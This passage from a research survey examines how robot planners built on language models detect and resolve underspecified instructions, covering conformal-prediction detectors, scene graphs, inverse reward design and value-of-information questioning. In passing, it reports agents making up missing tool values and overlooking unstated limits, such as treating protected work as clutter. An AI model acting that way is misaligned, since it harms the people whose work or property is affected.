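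The models that wrote code received no images, which could explain part of the drop in refusals. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because models that moved a simulated gripper step by step refused only 18% of the time, even though they received camera images and the same list of objects as in the text version. On three of the five tasks, they refused 172 of 210 requests for a plan in words but none of the simulated gripper trials. Each task had only one wording, and a language model labelled the simulated trials. However, six of the models also refused only 18% of 612 trials with a physical gripper.

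A language model that can explain in conversation why a full mug needs gentle handling may still write a cost function with no term for spilling the coffee. Sun and colleagues measured refusals, not missing terms, so their rates don't apply to this case. To find out how often it happens, an engineer would have to examine the cost functions themselves, because correct answers in a chat window are weak evidence that the code is correct.

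## Detecting that an instruction is underspecified

A robot that has chosen the wrong mug gets no warning while it moves, so software has to detect that the instruction is underspecified before the robot acts. Software often can't tell from the wording alone, so most detectors measure how strongly a language model favors one action. If the instruction is underspecified, the model should spread its confidence over several actions, or choose different ones when the software repeats the request.

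### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* introduced KnowNo, a detector that later work often uses as a baseline. It has four steps:

1. A language model receives the instruction, a list of the objects in the scene and some worked examples from other scenes. It writes four candidate next steps that differ in meaning, A to D. Software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
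2. The model receives the five options as a multiple-choice question, and software reads off the probability that the model assigns to each letter.
3. Software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These options form the prediction set.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The multiple-choice format avoids two problems with scoring whole sentences by having the model assign probabilities to single letters. A language model assigns probability to a sentence piece by piece, so long sentences score lower than short ones, and different wordings of the same action split the probability between them.

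The model's probabilities are often unreliable, so KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses cases with known answers. The researchers collect N such calibration cases and give each one a score:

score = 1 − f(x)_y

Here x is the case, y is its correct option, and f(x)_y is the probability the model gave to that option. A high score means the model had little confidence in the correct option. The researchers choose an error rate ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that score is q, the prediction set for a new instruction contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

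With 400 calibration cases and an error rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.7. The robot then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the owner says "move the mug" and the model gives 0.45 to the full mug, 0.35 to the empty one and 0.10 to a jug, the robot keeps both mugs and asks which one to move. If the model had given 0.85 to the full mug, the robot would have picked it up without asking.

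The method guarantees that

P(correct option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks, so the probability that it is among the lowest 341 is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This argument doesn't require a good model. A poor model produces high scores in calibration, which lower the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for, the share of kitchen tasks with a question rose from 67% to 86%, but the robot still chose the right plan in 87% of the tasks.

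The 85% is an average over all possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 400 could give a lower rate. The researchers therefore use a stricter version that reaches the target with 99% of calibration sets. For 400 cases, this means calibrating for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%, which moves the threshold from the 341st score to about the 357th and leads to more questions.

In tasks with several steps, each action alters the scene for the next, so KnowNo treats the whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the lowest confidence the model assigned to any correct step. The guarantee then covers the complete sequence.

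### What the guarantee assumes

KnowNo's guarantee, like ConformalNL2LTL's, holds only if new instructions resemble the calibration cases. Labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer tasks. The researchers suggest that a robot could collect its cases from its owner at home, but few owners would label 400.

KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the list of objects is accurate, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

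The success rate also averages over clear and ambiguous instructions. Suppose one instruction in ten is ambiguous, and a robot handles every clear one correctly but guesses wrong on every ambiguous one without asking. It succeeds 90% of the time and meets an 85% target, even though it hasn't detected any of the ambiguous instructions.

The researchers tested KnowNo on a simulated table with three kinds of vague wording: names ("receptacle" for a bowl), numbers ("a few blocks") and positions ("next to the green bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind). Of the methods they compared, KnowNo came closest to the 85% target overall. They then tested it on real robots, one sorting toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences and one working in an office kitchen.

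| Test | Target | Chose the right plan | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, never asks | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, never asks | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help was clearly useful. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan often enough to meet the target but completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee covers choosing an action, not carrying it out. The robot asked for help often partly because the researchers built the tests around ambiguity.

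A model's prediction set may be large because the instruction is ambiguous or because the task is hard. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists a later method that separates these causes. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also uses conformal prediction, but one layer down, to measure the uncertainty of a vision-language model that chooses among motions from a trained policy.

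### When every candidate omits the same condition

Suppose the only mug on the counter is full of coffee, and the owner says, "Move the mug to the end of the counter, quickly." The model lists the right end, the left end, the sink and the owner's hand as destinations, and gives the right end a score of 0.88 because a sink takes up the left. Only the right end remains as an option, so the robot doesn't ask. None of the candidates includes keeping the coffee in the mug, and KnowNo misses this omission because it only detects disagreement between candidates.

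More calibration data would not reveal the omission if the labeller marks "carry the mug to the right end" as correct. A spill would then count as a success, and the guarantee would still hold. The omission could show up only through the fifth option, "an option not listed here". If labellers chose it whenever all four candidates lacked a condition, the threshold would fall and the robot would ask more often. But they would first have to notice the omission, and the robot's question might still not mention coffee.

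KnowNo can catch a missing safety constraint when that constraint separates two candidate actions. In one of the researchers' examples, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot asks which bowl to use, and a sensible answer keeps the metal one out of the microwave. If the metal bowl were the only one on the counter, the candidate actions might all involve it, and the missing constraint could go unnoticed.

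How often this happens depends on how well the model lists the possible readings, and recent models can be poor at that. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) tested this with ambiguous database queries. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, covered every reading of a request in 16.0% of cases, compared with 74.1% for a much smaller model trained for the purpose. Database queries differ from household tasks, but in both, a prediction set can't contain a reading that the model never listed.

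Software agents show a similar weakness with unstated limits. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), agents usually found the evidence that should have restrained them but often failed to infer the limit. Some, for example, mistook protected work for old clutter. An agent that doesn't infer a limit is unlikely to list a candidate that respects it.

### Contrary results from AmbiK

Ivanova and colleagues repeated the kitchen test with GPT-3.5 on KnowNo's 300 tasks and got similar results. The robot succeeded in 79% of tasks and asked a question in 80% to 85% of them. By their count, only 170 of the tasks are ambiguous, so if the robot asked a question in 80% of all 300, it must have done so in at least 70 of the 130 clear ones.

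Their own data set of paired tasks, AmbiK, is harder, with about 23 objects in the average kitchen instead of three or four. They tested three conformal methods, KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, with a target of 80%. LAP also weighs whether each action is possible and safe. LofreeCP needs no access to the model's probabilities and relies on repeated answers, including how often each one recurs. The two baselines were a prompt that had the model label its own choice "certain" or "uncertain", and a robot that never asked. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all now old.

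The table shows some of the results. A good robot would ask about every preference task, since only the person can say what they prefer. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the ambiguous task produced a larger prediction set than its clear counterpart.

| Method and model | Asked, clear tasks | Asked, preference tasks | Larger set for the ambiguous twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
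| KnowNo, Llama 3 | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 20% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 2 | 100% | 99% | 3% |
| LofreeCP, Llama 3 | 75% | 77% | 44% |

Of the 23 combinations of method and model, 16 never asked, including four whose design did not allow it. One asked almost every time. The other six asked between 8% and 81% of the time, but they asked as often or more often on clear tasks than on preference tasks, allowing for small differences. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the GPT models in particular assign far too much confidence to their first choice, which leaves only one option in the set.

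They write that only LofreeCP exceeded 10% on the measure in the last column, but their table lists KnowNo at 16% to 40% in four of five setups. The table is more reliable because it lists the individual figures. Based on those figures, the methods separated the twins somewhat better than the text suggests, though still badly.

Even the table doesn't fit the other results. The researchers count a pair only if the clear task's set has at least one option and the ambiguous task's set has more. The ambiguous task's set must therefore have at least two options, so the robot should have asked for help. Yet with GPT-4, KnowNo never asked, although 16% of pairs counted. The prediction sets also contained the intended action far less often than an 80% target would suggest. With GPT-4, KnowNo's sets included only 2% to 9% of the keywords that identify that action, depending on the type of task. Many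 sets may have been empty. KnowNo asks for help when its set is empty, but the researchers' help rate counts an empty set as not asking.

These results are good evidence that a detector can do well on simple scenes and fail on crowded ones. They are weaker evidence against conformal prediction itself, because prediction sets that miss their target by so much suggest a problem with the candidates, the scoring or the implementation.

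### Plans that change when the prompt changes

KnowNo needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) instead measures how much the model's plans vary. The model plans the same command 15 times, each time with a new random selection of worked examples and a reshuffled list of objects. The software then converts the object names in each plan into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and averages the distance between every pair of plans.

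In their example, the command is "pick a block" and three plans choose the yellow, red and blue blocks respectively. The distances between these names are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, an average of about 2.2. If every plan had chosen the red block, the average would be zero.

Shuffling the list could expose a default like the earlier choice of mug_1, which the model picked only because it came first. But the method compares names, so if both objects are named "mug", the distance is zero even when the plans use different ones. It also compares only the words that fill slots in the plan, so it can't detect a missing speed or a missing condition about coffee.

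Park and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for commands known to be clear, so about one clear command in five will count as uncertain. For uncertain commands, a further prompt describes the robot's abilities and asks the model whether the robot can do the task. If it can, the command counts as ambiguous, and if not, as infeasible. With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the full method sorted 71.0% of commands correctly into clear, ambiguous and infeasible, compared with 53.2% for the best alternative. The feasibility prompt probably accounts for much of the gain, because the uncertainty score alone was barely better than older measures.

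### Looking the object up in the scene

Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, had the model check the scene directly. Their system, SG-CoT, uses a vision-language model to build a scene graph, which records the objects, their attributes and their relationships. The planner then looks up the parts it needs. For "pick the block inside the red bowl", it searches for red bowls, finds two, looks up what each contains, and asks whether the person means the yellow block or the blue one.

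The researchers ran 400 simulated trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 for each row of the table. They also ran CLARA for comparison.

| Situation | SG-CoT | CLARA |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects match the description | 77% | 48% |
| No object matches | 96% | 37% |
| The instruction uses a vague word, such as "something" | 99% | 70% |
| The instruction is clear | About 48% | About 53% |

The first three rows show how often the robot asked for clarification. Rana and colleagues don't report the last row, but it follows from their overall averages if all 400 trials count equally. For a clear instruction, only the correct action counted as a success, so the failures include wrong actions as well as needless questions. The robot handled only about half of the clear instructions correctly, which the high detection rates obscure.

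Two matching objects were harder to detect than a missing one. Rana and colleagues explain that a robot can still act when two blocks match, by picking either one, but cannot act when the block is missing. When the model received the entire scene graph in its prompt and could not query it, overall accuracy fell from 80% to 48%, even though the facts were the same. All the tests were simulated, and on real images the vision-language model could add false relations to the graph.

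A scene graph can show that a mug is full if the vision-language model records this, but it has no entry for how fast the owner wants the mug moved. It also doesn't record what the speaker is doing, which can be enough to identify the object they mean. In *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), the robot handles requests like "bring me that cup" by combining the words with a map of known objects and the direction in which the person is pointing. If it can't see the person, it turns towards the voice. The robot asks a question only if GPT-4o still can't identify the object. It asks once, then takes the most probable candidate.

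### Debates and specialised prompts

Another approach is to have several models examine the instruction. *Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) used debates among three small models. A leader either labeled the instruction clear or proposed a question, two followers agreed or objected, and the leader revised its proposal, for up to five rounds. The instructions had vague numbers ("a few red blocks"), vague names ("crimson") or vague positions ("near the yellow bowl").

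| Model | Detected alone | Detected when leading a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3% | 40.0% |

Debate helped the two weak models and hurt the strong one. The best debate did slightly worse than Gemma alone, and debates took 22 to 28 seconds on average. The researchers apparently scored only ambiguous instructions, so a model that asked about everything would have had a perfect score. Some of the instructions were also not ambiguous in practice. In a scene with red, yellow and green blocks, "crimson" can only mean red, so a robot would have been right to act without asking.

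In *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025) gave one model five different prompts. One asked it to analyse the instruction step by step, and the other four asked it to look for unclear wording, missing context, incomplete procedures and safety risks. Each prompt produced a score from 0 to 10. The researchers then used conformal prediction to compare the average and spread of the five scores with those of labelled examples, and classified the instruction as ambiguous, clear or uncertain.

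With Gemma 3 12B, the system classified 33 of 40 instructions correctly (82.5%). It detected 17 of the 20 ambiguous instructions and wrongly flagged four of the 20 clear ones as ambiguous. With Llama 3.2 11B, accuracy was 70%. Because the sample was only 40 instructions, Gemma's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 68% and 91%.

This is the only one of these detectors with a prompt specifically for safety gaps, so it is the most promising for finding missing constraints. However, Gemma caught only three of the five instructions with safety-critical gaps, compared with all five with unclear wording. Five examples are too few to show that safety gaps are harder to detect, but a missed one could injure a patient.

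The detectors therefore cover different gaps:

| Signal | Gaps it can reveal | Gaps it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence spread over listed steps | References, places and amounts, if the candidates differ in them | Any condition that all the candidates omit |
| Plans that vary between prompts | References to objects with different names | Objects with the same name, and speed or force |
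| Lookups in a scene graph | Duplicate objects, missing objects, vague nouns | How to carry out the action |
| Debate between models | Vague numbers, names and positions | Missing constraints, which the test did not include |
| Specialised prompts | Unclear wording, missing steps, some safety risks | Conditions that depend on facts outside the prompt |

### Tests with newer models

Most of these robot studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Much of the more recent evidence comes from chat and software agents, and suggests that recognising a gap and asking about it are separate skills. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often identified ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but overwhelmingly answered such questions directly in ordinary use. Supplying relevant documents made the models even less likely to ask. A detailed description of a kitchen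 might have the same effect on a robot's planner, though Su and Cardie did not test that.

Similarly, when a tool needs a value that is missing, agents tend to make one up, according to earlier work cited in *AgentAbstain* (2026). For a robot, that value could be a distance or a speed.

Instructing a model to ask clarifying questions does not reliably help. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Correct-Detect* (2025), which tested ambiguous pronouns, found the same difficulty in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It detected 73% to 84% of the ambiguous cases, depending on the prompt, but resolved only 36% to 42% of the clear ones correctly.

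Training an agent to choose between asking and answering works better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. The instructions were text only, with no scene that could make a clear sentence ambiguous.

*CATWAY* (November 2026) concerns robots, though it tested three small models on written descriptions. It estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe by combining a vote over ten sampled answers with the model's graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. The vote alone was too coarse because the ten samples often agree, and a unanimous vote doesn't show how much doubt there is. With two of six model configurations, a robot that relied only on the vote never carried out a clear instruction, but the combined estimate avoided this problem.

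The system's settings came from household instructions and stayed fixed for the other tests. On new household instructions, it did significantly better than the alternatives in all 18 comparisons, on a scale that weighted errors by seriousness. In two new environments, a production cell and a mobile robot, it did significantly better in only nine of 18 comparisons, though it was never significantly worse. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests.

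*AM-Bench* (2026) examined how much recent software agents would gain from answers to their questions. How often the agents asked varied more with the software around the model than with the model, so the design of a robot's planner may matter as much here as the choice of language model. Answers would have raised the success rate by an estimated 15 percentage points when the goal was missing or ambiguous, but would have done much less to prevent constraint violations. An agent without a clear goal has an obvious reason to ask, whereas one that lacks a constraint can finish the task without asking.

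## Filling gaps without asking

Answering a robot's questions about every unclear point in an instruction could take its owner as much effort as moving the mug themselves. The robot can settle some of those points from evidence it already has, provided it treats the stated objective as evidence of what the owner wants and not as a complete definition.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to rewards. People write a reward with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others. The method infers which true rewards could have led a competent designer to write the given one.

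### Lava that the designer did not foresee

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward does not cover lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

The method instead gives each possible set of true weights w a probability:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w)

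Here w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote, M for the situations she had in view, and P(w) for the prior, the probability of w before anyone reads her reward. The middle term is the chance that a designer whose true weights are w would have written w̃ for M:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward, under w, that a robot earns by following w̃ in M. β sets how good a designer Alice is, and when β is 0 she writes rewards at random.

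Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Dirt costs 1 per square, and she writes a reward that sends the robot over the dirt. If grass truly costs 3 per square, the grass route costs 12, and with β = 1 and only these two behaviours to choose between, she would pick dirt 99.8% of the time. If grass costs only 1, the grass route costs 4 and she would pick dirt 12% of the time. If the two grass costs start out equally likely, her choice of dirt raises the probability of the higher one from 50% to 89%.

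Neither route contains lava, so Alice would have written the same reward whether the penalty for lava was 1 or 100. Her reward therefore leaves the prior probabilities for lava unchanged.

That uncertainty helps only if the planner uses it. Suppose a new map offers a short route over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over six squares of dirt. If the prior gives a lava cost of 100 a 1% chance, the short route costs 4.99 on average, so a planner that minimises average cost drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the path with the lowest worst-case cost across the sample. If the sample includes a lava cost of 100, the short route could cost 103, so the robot takes the detour.

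In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It did so even when it had no label for lava and received only 50 raw measurements per square. The problem was harder when the reward depended on a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

A cost function that an engineer tested only with empty mugs has the same gap as Alice's reward. It doesn't specify how much the coffee matters, so a cautious controller would carry a full mug gently, if some measurement distinguishes full mugs from empty ones. But the controller would be cautious about everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. More evidence narrows the uncertainty. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*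 (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the software treats each one as evidence of the intended reward.

### An intact vase in a busy room

The state of a room can also be evidence of what a person wants. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it.

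The more often a careless person has walked past a vase, the less likely it is to be intact. Suppose a careless person has a one in ten chance of breaking the vase each time she passes, and a careful person never breaks it. After one pass, the vase is almost as likely to be intact if the person is careless as if she is careful. After 30 passes, it has only a 4% chance of being intact if she is careless, so an intact vase is about 24 times as likely if she is careful.

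The algorithm makes this comparison for whole rewards. For each candidate, it adds up the probabilities of all past behaviour that could have led to the present state, and picks the reward that makes this state most likely. It then adds that reward to the stated one, with a weight to balance the two.

Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with simpler rules that penalise change. In a room with a moving toy train, a rule against any deviation from the initial state made the robot immediately break the train to keep it in the same place, while a robot using the algorithm left the train alone. In another test, one of Alice's batteries was gone and the train was still running. The algorithm inferred that she would accept using up batteries to keep the train running, but the rules against change treated battery use as damage.

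All of this assumes that people's choices produced the state of the room. If the vase arrived yesterday, it has survived only one crossing, but a robot that assumes 30 will be as confident as if there had been 30. A mug that someone put down at the edge of the counter when the phone rang may look like it belongs there. To distinguish what people chose from what happened by chance, the algorithm needs an accurate model of how the room changes by itself, which Shah and colleagues supplied by hand.

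A vase that nobody walks near also survives whether or not people care about it. The algorithm inferred almost no preference about the vase when it was given Alice's exact starting point and her route never came near the vase, and the robot broke the vase on its own route. The robot avoided the vase when the algorithm had to consider every possible starting point, because some routes from those points would have passed it.

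The original tests used small grid worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated bodies with joints, where it reproduced a skill from a single state.

In the owner's kitchen, a dry counter suggests that people there avoid spills or wipe them up, and a row of mugs at the left end suggests which end the owner means. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, studied the second kind of inference. They had 72 people arrange household objects in virtual pantries, fridges and other storage spaces, then tested whether software could place further objects as each person would. Software that used both a person's earlier arrangements and the current one did better than software that used only one or the other. Real people were also less consistent than the invented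 users in earlier data sets, who followed fixed rules such as keeping produce on the middle shelf. So the row of mugs may show just one of several acceptable places.

### What a choice of words reveals

Suppose a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight happens to be the most expensive. Judging by the choice alone, the customer may like expensive flights. But they could have said "the expensive flight" and did not, so the airline probably mattered more. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model that uses both clues:

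p(words | preferences, options) = α × p_action + (1 − α) × p_reward

The first term is the chance that a speaker would use these words to pick out the best option available now. The second is the chance that the speaker would use them to describe the preferences themselves. Lin and colleagues weighted the two equally.

The model was tested on a booking game in which one player had hidden preferences over eight features of a flight and described the flight they wanted to another player. The model then had to predict the best of three flights in new sets, where guessing would be right a third of the time. It was right 59.1% of the time, only slightly better than the 57.8% it achieved with the reward term alone. With the action term alone, it was right 52.8% of the time. Picking the better term for each round with hindsight would have given 62.9%, but the model has no reliable way to do that.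 For example, a customer who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be identifying a flight.

An owner who says "quickly" may mean this mug or every mug from now on. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, represent this ambiguity as a horizon, the number of future situations the speaker has in mind. In their simulations, a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker did overgeneralised, and performed worse than one that took the words literally. Inferring the horizon together with the speaker's preferences reduced this risk.

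### How Masked IRL interprets "stay away"

A demonstration can supply what an instruction leaves out. *Masked IRL* uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations. In the paper's test task, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A user guides the arm along a curve and says "Stay away". The instruction doesn't say what to avoid, and the curve alone could mean that the user wants to avoid the laptop, stay near the person, or both.

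GPT-5 receives a description of the scene, the original command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. Its prompt asks for a clearer command that explains how the two paths differ. If the demonstration bends away from the laptop, the answer should be "Stay away from the laptop". If it avoids two objects, GPT-5 should list a command for each. DEMONSTRATE also treats a detour as a sign of something to avoid, but has no sentence to help identify what that thing is.

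GPT-4o then marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene matter for the clarified command. During training, software adds random noise to each unmarked number and penalises the reward model if its score changes, so the model learns to ignore those numbers. This is more complex than deleting them, but it lets the demonstrations partly correct a wrong mark, whereas a wrongly deleted number can't be recovered.

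In the table, precision is the share of marked numbers that were important, and recall is the share of important numbers that were marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Clarification removed many irrelevant numbers. The fall in recall is small enough to be chance, but missing a relevant number is the more worrying error because training then teaches the reward model to ignore it, which amounts to a missing constraint.

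With clear instructions, masking reached similar performance with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that only fed the words into the reward model. With ambiguous instructions, the full system picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than the earlier method without clarification. The 21.4% figure combines the effects of clarification and masking, and it comes from just six simulated preferences, each about one object. The researchers also trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

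On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the gap between the chosen path and the best available path was 44.8% smaller with Masked IRL than with the earlier method. This test repeated the comparison of masking methods and apparently did not include ambiguous instructions.

### Defaults that come with the prior

All these methods need assumptions from their designers, which can bring back the unstated defaults that inference was supposed to replace. The prompt in Masked IRL includes an example in which the arm passes high above the table and over the laptop. It gives "Stay away from the table" as the correct reading, on the grounds that people judge distance from a flat object like a laptop horizontally. A user who lifted the mug to protect the laptop would get the wrong reward.

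Inverse reward design involves a similar hidden choice. Rewards are relative, so designers must choose a baseline for judging a path's worst case. If the baseline is staying put, a very uncertain robot will tend not to move. "Inverse Reward Design" reports better results when the baseline is typical behaviour on the original map, but says the best choice probably depends on the situation.

Language models can also supply priors, but these may be worse than a crude rule. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a starting reward for a walking task, and a second, learned reward was meant to correct it. The starting reward used the right three quantities (forward speed, upright posture and torso height) but combined them in a way that rewarded not walking. The learned reward first had to cancel part of this, and training was slower than with a simple reward for an upright torso.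 On a different set of tasks, however, the language model's reward was the best of the three starting points tested.

One remedy is to keep a prior only where evidence supports it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with weights learned from demonstrations. They keep the weights for features that the user demonstrated consistently, discard what the robot inferred about features the user neglected, and push the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. In simulations where the user then answered only a few questions, this improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method. A language model judges which features are irrelevant, however, so its defaults can still affect the weights.

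### Models of how people choose

To infer preferences from behaviour, a robot needs a model of how people behave. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows that the robot's conclusion can depend heavily on this model. Suppose a person walks along a pavement beside some grass, and a robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who is just walking is equally likely to take either route if both are allowed. A robot that assumes this and starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed would lower it to one third after seeing the person on the pavement. If the grass were allowed, someone trying to teach the robot would show this by walking on it. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden, even if the person was just walking.

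Milli and Dragan prove that, when people and robots share a goal, a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is not. In their tests on demonstrations from 60 people in a simple grid world, the robot that assumed teaching did no better than the one that didn't, even when people were trying to teach, probably because some taught more than others. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference. Sumers and colleagues had more success with a similar approach, but their simulated speakers followed the listener's model exactly. A household robot is probably safer assuming that people act on their preferences without choosing each action or word to inform it.

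### Wrong guesses that nobody notices

In about a quarter of the ambiguous cases in Masked IRL, none of the clarified commands had the intended meaning. Nothing in the process flags these cases, so the reward model can train on a wrong command. Cautious planning doesn't help either when the wrong guess is confident, because it responds only to uncertainty.

However, demonstrations can contain a warning sign. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a user shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup, always keeping it upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The user may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations fit both explanations, but standard methods assume the user doesn't care. Merker and colleagues compare each feature's variation in the demonstrations with its variation in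 simulated behaviour that either pursued or ignored it. If a relevant feature varies as much as it does when ignored, the robot names it and requests new demonstrations.

A study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested this kind of request. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only requested more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned before requesting them. These effects are small. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study did not test how well a robot can detect which feature was neglected.

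The warning sign also depends on variation in the demonstrations. If the owner gives every demonstration with an empty mug, the amount of coffee never changes, so the method cannot detect that it matters.

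## Which layer should ask the question

Demonstrations, word choice and the state of the room leave some questions about an instruction that only the owner can answer. Asking takes the owner's time, so the robot needs a rule for deciding which questions are worth asking. Applying that rule requires information about the words, the scene and the motion, and each layer has only part of it.

### When a question is worth its cost

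Decision theorists judge a question by its value of information, which is how much better the expected result becomes if the agent acts after hearing the answer instead of now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for language model agents as follows:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here θ is something the user might want, b(θ) is its probability, and U(θ, a) is the value of action a if the user wants θ. V(b) is the expected value of the best action now. For each possible answer y to the question q, the agent revises its probabilities to b_y and finds the best action again. It asks q only if VoI(q) exceeds c, the cost of the question.

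Suppose there is a 20% chance that the robot has picked the wrong mug, and that the loss is 1 for moving the wrong mug and 0.3 for asking a question. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A correct answer would remove that loss, but asking would add a loss of 0.3, so the robot should move the mug without asking.

Suppose the robot is about to heat soup in the microwave, and there is a 20% chance that the bowl it has picked is metal. If using a metal bowl means a loss of 50, the expected loss is 10 and the robot should ask. Even if the owner answered wrongly one time in 20, the question would be worth 7.5. With reliable answers, asking about the mug is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 30%, while asking about the bowl is worthwhile above 0.6%.

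The robot is 80% confident in both cases, so a rule based on confidence alone would treat them alike. With the threshold of 0.3 from the earlier example, KnowNo would act both times.

A question isn't useful if the answer wouldn't change the robot's action, and a quick precaution can make a question unnecessary. If the robot can't tell whether a mug is full, it can carry it as though it were. By the earlier calculation, this takes 1.37 seconds instead of 0.68, so an answer could save at most 0.69 seconds, which is less time than the owner would need to hear the question. For many missing constraints, the robot rarely needs to ask once one of its layers has identified the risk.

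To apply the formula, Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate the probabilities and predict the user's replies to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers set the stakes themselves, for example by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess at an animal. Someone would also have to set a number for how bad it is when a household robot chooses the wrong mug, which would add another unstated default.

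*CATWAY* puts such costs in a table that an operator can edit. By default, a needless question costs 1, carrying out an ambiguous instruction costs 5, and carrying out an unsafe one costs 20. With these costs, if an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot acts when the probability that it is clear exceeds 5/6, about 83%. If it is either clear or unsafe, the probability must exceed 18/19, about 95%. The table gives all ambiguous instructions the same cost, whether the result is a harmless mix-up of mugs or a broken heirloom. It does keep the arithmetic out of the language model, which is sensible because, in work the paper cites, models that were told the penalties for errors hardly changed their behaviour or moved only part of the way towards the best policy.

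### What each layer could ask about

| Layer | What it has information about | A question it could prompt | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The sentence and what such words usually mean | "Which mug do you mean?" | The outcome of the motion |
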